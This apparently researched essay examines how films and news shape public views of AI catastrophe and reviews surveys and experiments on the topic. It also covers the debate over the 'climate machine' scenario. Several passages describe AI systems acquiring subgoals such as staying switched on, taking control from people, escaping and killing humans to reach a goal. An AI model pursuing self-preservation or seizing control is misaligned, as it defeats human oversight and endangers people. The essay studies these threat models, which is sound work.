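The people who believed the films were therefore more hopeful, even though the films include killer robots. Nader and colleagues report that the difference on takeover is statistically significant, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. The direction of influence is uncertain for every result in the table, because people who already expect machines to become very capable will find the machines in films more realistic.

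*Scary Robots*, a nationally representative British survey by Cave and Coughlan published in 2019, presented people with four hopeful and four fearful narratives about AI. According to Kelley and colleagues, a strong majority of the eight aroused more concern than excitement, so at least one of the hopeful ones must have done so. The survey shows how people react to a story presented to them, but not how years of watching such stories have affected them.

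A quarter of the people in the British survey thought AI meant robots, and only 42 per cent could give a plausible definition of it. Some of the opinions about AI recorded in surveys may therefore be about humanoid machines, which the climate scenario does not require.

Comparisons between heavy and light viewers can miss an effect that films have on everyone, even with a larger sample. If films had made the whole population a little more nervous about AI, including people who only heard about them from others, the two groups would give the same answers and a survey could find no effect of viewing. To detect the effect, researchers would need a comparison group of people who had never come across the stories, and there are probably very few of them in the United States or Britain.

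### An experiment with a robot film

An experiment can avoid the problem of people choosing what they watch, because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two feature films. One group saw *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other saw *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a science-fiction film without robots. The students then answered questions about service robots for elderly people, and answered most of them again about two weeks later.

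The robot film gave students a clearer idea of what such robots could do. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the clarity of their idea a full point higher than the other group rated theirs, and nearly all of that difference remained two weeks later.

It did not measurably change their willingness to use one. The difference was 0.16 points on the same kind of scale, with a margin of error of about half a point. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly a thousand participants, so this experiment cannot rule out a modest effect.

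Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. Multiplying the three links (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives an indirect gain of 0.30 points. That is more than the total difference between the groups, so something else about the film must have made students less willing to use the robots. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also put people off it.

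The indirect effect is also less secure than the experiment's other results. Students were randomly assigned a film, but the experiment did not control how clear their ideas were or how well robots fitted their principles. Students who were already comfortable with the idea of a robot carer might have scored higher on all three measures whichever film they watched.

The experiment gives little support to narrative transportation, because the two films absorbed their audiences equally and the results did not depend on how absorbed each student was. The only robot in the experiment was friendly, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous invention might produce more negative results. In *Colossus*, for example, a clearer idea of the machine gives viewers no reason to want one.

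### Disasters and good futures

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest to learn what they imagine when they hear the word "AI", which a questionnaire about support for AI may not reveal. They excluded students of science and engineering and anyone working in information technology. They did not seek out science-fiction fans, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked the genre. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 30 with other students between October 2024 and February 2025.

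The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student really expected. This matters because a person may describe a robot war in detail without expecting one.

The students easily imagined bad futures, which resembled films. One described a world in flames where people ran away and fought robots, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title in this way and left the interviewer to infer what they meant.

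Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it themselves. One student said that he had never seen *The Terminator* but that it had influenced him anyway. Cultivation and transportation both begin with someone watching or reading a story, so neither explains his case very well.

Some of the bad futures didn't involve war. One student worried that machines would do everything for people, and that people would sit at home all day feeling useless, like the passengers in *WALL-E*. Underhill ends up in much the same position in "With Folded Hands".

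Students described good futures more briefly and abstractly than disasters. They mentioned better healthcare, education and security, or robots that would cook and wash the dishes. The most common theme was ease, and many of these futures were slightly more convenient versions of the present. The disasters were mostly set one or two centuries ahead and changed society completely. Students mentioned only a few hopeful examples from fiction, and some had to borrow from the opening scenes of films, before anything goes wrong.

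More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some who chose the good future explained that they were trying to stay optimistic, so Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some of them did not actually find it easier.

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think the students had plenty of hope but few stories to express it with, because science fiction supplies many plots about disaster and hardly any about success. This is plausible, but the interviews cannot establish it. Even without films, disasters might be easier to describe than contentment, because a disaster is a series of events, which contentment mostly isn't. Researchers could test their explanation by asking the same questions about a technology that film-makers have ignored.

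Whatever its cause, the gap could matter when people give an AI instructions. Someone who asks an AI to improve the climate should be able to describe an improved climate, and these students found this hard. If politicians and voters have the same difficulty, they may describe the outcome they want only vaguely, even when they know exactly which outcomes they fear.

Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This might produce a fuller description of the goal than "improve the climate". However, they warn that visions of a good future for everyone often reflect the interests of rich countries.

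### What the students expected

Few students treated the films as forecasts. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The usual view was that the stories contain some truth but greatly exaggerate it. One student told the interviewer that films need conflict to attract an audience and so are "not painting the future". Many still expected milder versions of the same problems, such as depending too much on machines or losing control of them.

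A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so negative that they became more positive about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

Students who thought the darkest scenarios possible usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. A danger that distant gives people little reason to act now, which may help explain why existential risk was the weakest theme when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Vicsek and Pinter also think that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. People could easily dismiss Russell's climate machine this way, since an AI that decides to remove the human race sounds like *The Terminator* to anyone who hasn't heard the reasoning behind it.

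Students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many of the students interviewed in 2021 and 2022 had used nothing more advanced than an assistant such as Siri, which several did not regard as real AI, and their ideas often came mainly from science fiction. By 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. The earlier group often assumed that AI would not make real art for a very long time, if ever. By the later interviews, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

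Using AI made the films seem less far-fetched to some students, because a program could already hold a fluent conversation, but others thought such a program showed how much the films exaggerate. Using AI also did little to close the imagination gap. When students based their good futures on tools they had used, those futures tended to look like the present.

The two sets of interviews involved different students, so they can't be used to track how any one student's views changed. News coverage also changed over those years, which could account for some of the difference. The sample is small, young and educated, and comes from one city. Vicsek and Pinter do not claim that their counts apply to Hungarians in general, although most of the films their students mentioned are familiar in many countries.

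### Dark images and favourable attitudes

The interview and survey findings seem to conflict. Students in Budapest brought up *The Terminator*, while film-goers in Riek's survey who had seen more robot films liked robots better.

In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven per cent named something from science fiction, and many of those examples were menacing. *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet, came up 35 times, while the *Star Trek* series, which has a friendly android, came up five times. Yet people who named a fictional AI supported the real technology about as much as everyone else, after allowing for differences such as education and politics.

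A separate group, 13 per cent of the sample, described AI itself as dangerous, for instance because it might take over the world, spy on people or destroy jobs. They were less supportive by about a quarter of a point on the scale from 0 to 4. Watching science fiction did not make people more likely to answer this way. So thinking of Skynet and fearing AI were largely separate, and only the fear was associated with opposition.

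This fits how the students talked. A film can supply the first picture that comes to someone's mind, and they can then decide it is silly. One student said that she had immediately thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not think the future would be like that.

Self-selection probably explains much of the remaining link between viewing and enthusiasm. Even frightening films may also create some excitement by making a technology vivid, as *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) did for virtual reality. The positive link was strongest for mind uploading, which people know almost entirely from fiction. However, following science news was linked to even more support for mind uploading than watching science fiction was.

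Together, the studies make it unlikely that science fiction has frightened large numbers of people into opposing AI. They give better support to the narrower claim that films shape how people picture an AI disaster. That could still distort public debate, because people who picture an army of robots may not recognise a danger that develops through a series of sensible decisions to make electricity cheaper.

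### The plot about a badly chosen goal

None of these studies separates stories in which a machine rebels from stories in which it carries out a careless order. Riek and colleagues grouped *2001*, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* as films with negative portrayals. Brewer and colleagues asked only how often people watched science fiction. The students in Budapest mostly described uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world that no longer needed people. Vicsek and Pinter do not report whether any student said what the machines had been told to do.

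Nader and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of AI in 15 films, series and games. In *I, Robot*, a computer takes over because of how it interprets its laws, and 51 per cent called the film's portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films and 29 per cent for *The Matrix*. But *Her*, a love story, scored 54 per cent. People were rating the AI as a whole, including its voice, body and manners, so the scores only hint at whether they found its reasons for taking over realistic.

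The other hint comes from the focus groups that Nader and colleagues held at the University of Texas before the survey. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and this person rejected the film version. The participant thought the more likely danger was an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" that would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

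This scenario closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and the brilliant but blundering AI that Pinker ridicules. The participant offered it as an alternative to what films show, so it may have come from an essay or lecture. The groups included computer science students, who were more likely than most people to have heard the argument.

The plots suggest different precautions. Someone who fears a rebellion may want AI without feelings or ambitions, while someone who has understood the climate-machine story is more likely to ask who wrote the machine's instructions, what they left out and whether anyone can still switch it off. A survey that measures only support for AI would give these two people the same score.

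Researchers could test whether people want different safeguards after reading a story in which a machine turns against its makers than after one in which it does exactly what they asked. Each person would read one of two versions of the same story, with the same machine and the same number of deaths, then say which safeguards they wanted, and answer again a few weeks later.

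## How the scenario is used in public debate

In September and October 2026, newspapers in several countries reported a scenario that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, had described in an interview with The Atlantic. Hinton, who had recently taken part in a closed briefing for American lawmakers, imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, he thought a moderately intelligent system might decide that eliminating people would be an efficient way to do it, but a more intelligent one might understand that the order was meant to make the world better for people.

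Hinton here concedes much to Pinker, who doubts that a brilliant machine would misread a simple request. His remaining worry, which is closer to Omohundro's, is that a very capable system could create its own subgoals, such as staying switched on, and take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, put the subgoals in the headline. Other writers kept the carbon dioxide example but left out the concession. In Lee (2026), *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"*, a South Korean column whose title means "AI answered: get rid of humans", the AI concludes that removing people is the perfect solution. In TSN's *«Крестный отец ИИ» предупредил об уничтожении человечества*, a Ukrainian report, a superintelligent machine is ordered to solve global warming and might kill everyone. Hinton had attributed that mistake to the less intelligent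 machine, but within about a week his example had become the version that Pinker ridicules.

### Why researchers and reporters tell it

In a 2019 New York Times essay, which The Lowdown Blog reposted, Russell used his climate machine to argue for a different way of building AI. He first discusses social media algorithms already in use, which maximise clicks by manipulating what people like, with results he calls disastrous for democratic systems. The climate machine is an example of the same mistake with far more intelligence and reach. Some researchers say people can always switch such a machine off, but Russell thinks this makes no more sense than saying one can always play better moves than a superhuman chess program.

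In September 2026, reporters had a more immediate reason to want an example. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030 or so. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Many readers wanted to know how this could happen, and Coxon admitted that he found specific scenarios very difficult to convey.

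Several news organisations have used Bostrom's paperclip machine to explain how AI could cause human extinction. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* says that people who worry about extinction don't usually expect the *Terminator* films to come true, and uses the machine to explain what they do expect. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, uses it to explain how an AI could kill people without malice, because they were in the way. Soares, now MIRI's president, made the same point without the paperclip example in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He expects escaped AIs to change the planet until people cannot survive, if the AIs have any goal that more computers would serve and no reason to keep the planet habitable.

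The students in Budapest mostly pictured uprisings when they imagined a bad future with AI, so this scenario is useful for showing how an AI could do harm without rebelling. It may also get more attention than it deserves because it is easy to tell. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" of this kind, but that an easy subject isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

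### Killing without malice and killing without intent

A machine that bears no malice may still intend to kill people. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all human beings, by who intends the killing. Their categories, in order, are nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, and an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one that fits.

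They do not discuss the climate machine, but their test separates versions of it that people often treat as one story.

| Version | What happens to people | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's radio version | The machine gets rid of them to lower carbon dioxide | Intended by an AI |
| Bengio's version | The machine designs a virus | Intended by an AI |
| Russell's ocean version | They suffocate because the machine's method uses up oxygen | Unintentional |
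| Bostrom's paperclip maximiser | The factories take what they need to live | Unintentional, unless the machine kills them to stop them interfering |
| Russell's version with a ban on killing | They have fewer and fewer children | Outside the taxonomy |

In the first two versions, the deaths are a means to the goal, so they are intended, just as a hired killer intends a death even if he has nothing against the victim. Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling birth rates, and therefore the last version, because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, though they apologise in case this omission is a moral failing.

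In their own example of unintentional omnicide, robots gradually take over most work and then most consumption, until covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. This doesn't require a badly worded order, and it resembles the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A vague goal plays a larger part in their story about an AI that intends to kill, in which people let AI systems pursue aims as broad as ensuring that a business makes a profit. The systems eventually build an economy that doesn't need people, and harvest humans and the rest of the living world for materials and fuel.

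Different precautions would help in the two cases. A rule against killing would help in Russell's radio version, at least until the machine found a way around it, but it would do little to protect people whose food supply disappears through thousands of ordinary land purchases.

### The complaint that it is fantasy

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the disaster arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thinks AI companies like them because they help with recruiting. But the arguments could help with recruiting and still be correct, and his remark gives no reason to think that a machine with a badly chosen goal would behave well.

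In the CNN article that Scripps News carried, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim has to be possible to prove or disprove. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, similarly calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

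This objection is good against a figure such as Hubinger's 10 per cent, which nobody can check before the ten years are up, but weaker against the steps of the climate story. Researchers have tested whether agents ask before filling a gap in their instructions. They can also calculate what would happen to atmospheric carbon dioxide if everybody died, and the result counts against the story.

Soares's argument is harder to test, because he says that the details of the killing don't matter and that a machine that improved itself would find methods beyond human imagination. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this sort of appeal "handwaving". He accepts it in conversation or debate, but thinks that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence. The distinction is useful because a story can be a good reason to investigate something even when it is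 a poor basis for a law.

In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, ranks the paperclip scenario as the second least probable of five. He says the story "confuses intelligence with power". A machine trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protests. People already oppose data centres in this way. A machine told to improve the climate might meet less resistance, at least at first, because many people would want what it was building.

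People who want no regulation at all can also use the comparison with science fiction. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks technology can solve every material problem. They find that he associates his critics with Frankenstein and the Terminator, and treats worries about inequality or ethics as ideological or irrational. Critics of present harms who call extinction a film plot may have their own concerns dismissed as science fiction too.

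### The complaint that it is a distraction

Some critics object more to the attention the scenario takes up than to how far-fetched it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee took a similar view, judging catastrophe less likely than nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it did not rule catastrophe out.

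A column in the Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), lists environmental damage from data centres and lost jobs among the harms that warnings like Coxon's draw attention away from. For anyone interested in AI and the climate, data centres are a more immediate subject than Russell's machine. The column's main argument is that the danger lies with the people in charge. It quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who wrote that describing the break-in at Hugging Face as rogue agents escaping from cages hides the fact that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

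Mitchell's criticism applies better to stories in which a machine rebels than to those in which it obeys, because in Russell's story somebody chose the wrong goal. But these stories rarely identify who chose it. In retellings of Hinton's example, "you" or "we" give the order, and readers don't learn which company sold the machine, which government bought it or who profited from the wording.

The column also raises the suspicion of "doom-bragging", in which a company advertises its product by warning how dangerous it is. Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of bragging, because companies use a prospectus to list whatever could go wrong, and the column offers prudence as another explanation.

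Policy scholars make a broader version of the complaint. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of the future that guides what institutions fund and regulate. They compare MIRI's warning about superintelligence and Andreessen's manifesto with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present injustice. MIRI asks for global control of AI development, Andreessen wants no regulation, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev think that each vision makes some policies look like the only sensible ones, and that accounts which treat the future as settled crowd out more practical regulation. Because they use only one text for each camp, they can show what the camps ask for, but not whether any government changed its position.

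Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) name governments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction" from AI in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the warning, helped draft a California bill, SB 1047. Critics said that such proposals steered debate from immediate threats towards speculative ones.

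The examples show that politicians have adopted the language of extinction, but not that present harms received less attention as a result. SB 1047 would have kept attention on companies by requiring them to test their models and making them legally liable, and the state's governor rejected it. Bareis and colleagues also say that Andreessen's ties to the US vice president helped to move extinction risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with his manifesto, which Oldenburg and Papyshev chose to represent the camp opposed to such worries.

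These cases come from the introduction to their article, which mainly reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk. Many of the papers compare AI to a human rival or assume that it will become conscious. The papers rarely discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions that would have to hold before it could happen. In the climate story, that would mean asking how the AI got control of the power stations.

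*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into several claims. One is that such talk increases hype and investment. The paper examines whether hype and investment have increased, whether talk of extinction is the cause, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. It suggests that the reverse may have happened, with ChatGPT attracting the money and the faster development that followed making more people worry about extinction.

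### An experimental test

The claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested it in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans.

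In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, the headlines were all about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing quality would be the same across groups. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

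The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and people in every group considered those harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

There was slight evidence of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a margin of error from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect remains possible,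 but a drop as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

Five headlines are little exposure compared with months of news. The ratings also don't capture the scarcity that critics worry about, because a person can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

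### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument in person may change people's views more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

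The survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after, and their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median makes the rise look larger than it was, because people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the median could move only by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

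The respondents had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question, without the assumption about companies, was 5 per cent. Another 40 people at Harvard answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. There was no control group, such as an audience surveyed before and after a talk on another subject, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speaker. Nobody asked about present harms or checked a month later whether the new estimates had lasted.

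The event changed newcomers' estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin had asked whether language models might understand human goals better because they learn from human writing, much as Hinton's more intelligent system might. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh that question, although two people are far too few to establish a trend.

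### Which simplifications do harm

Critch and Tsimerman say they publish their scenarios mainly to answer "But how?". They add that raising or even acknowledging such scenarios can seem fantastical, even when everyone privately thinks they make sense. In response to the charge that the scenarios are a distraction, *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Russell's essay connects the two, since his social media algorithms and his climate machine go wrong in the same way.

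Even a very simplified account can explain how optimizing an incomplete measure can ruin what the measure leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about when this happens, but anyone can get the basic idea from the story of King Midas. The paperclip example also conveys it, even though paperclips are a silly goal and nobody explains how the machine works.

A more harmful flaw is making the machine too stupid to know what people meant. A listener who notices this may reject the whole argument, including the part about machines that understand what people meant but have other goals. Including Hinton's one-sentence concession makes the story stronger. A teller could also correct the carbon arithmetic by giving the machine a target for emissions rather than for the concentration in the air.

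Another problem is that the story starts with the machine already in charge, which leaves out the decisions that voters and officials could still influence and the people who would make them. A writer could easily include both. Suppose that a government fines an electricity company for its emissions but not for power cuts, and the company tells an AI to keep the fines as low as possible. The AI cuts off the districts where the fewest customers complain. That story has an incomplete goal, a machine without malice and two organisations that readers could hold responsible. However, it doesn't end in extinction, so it doesn't explain how AI could kill everybody.
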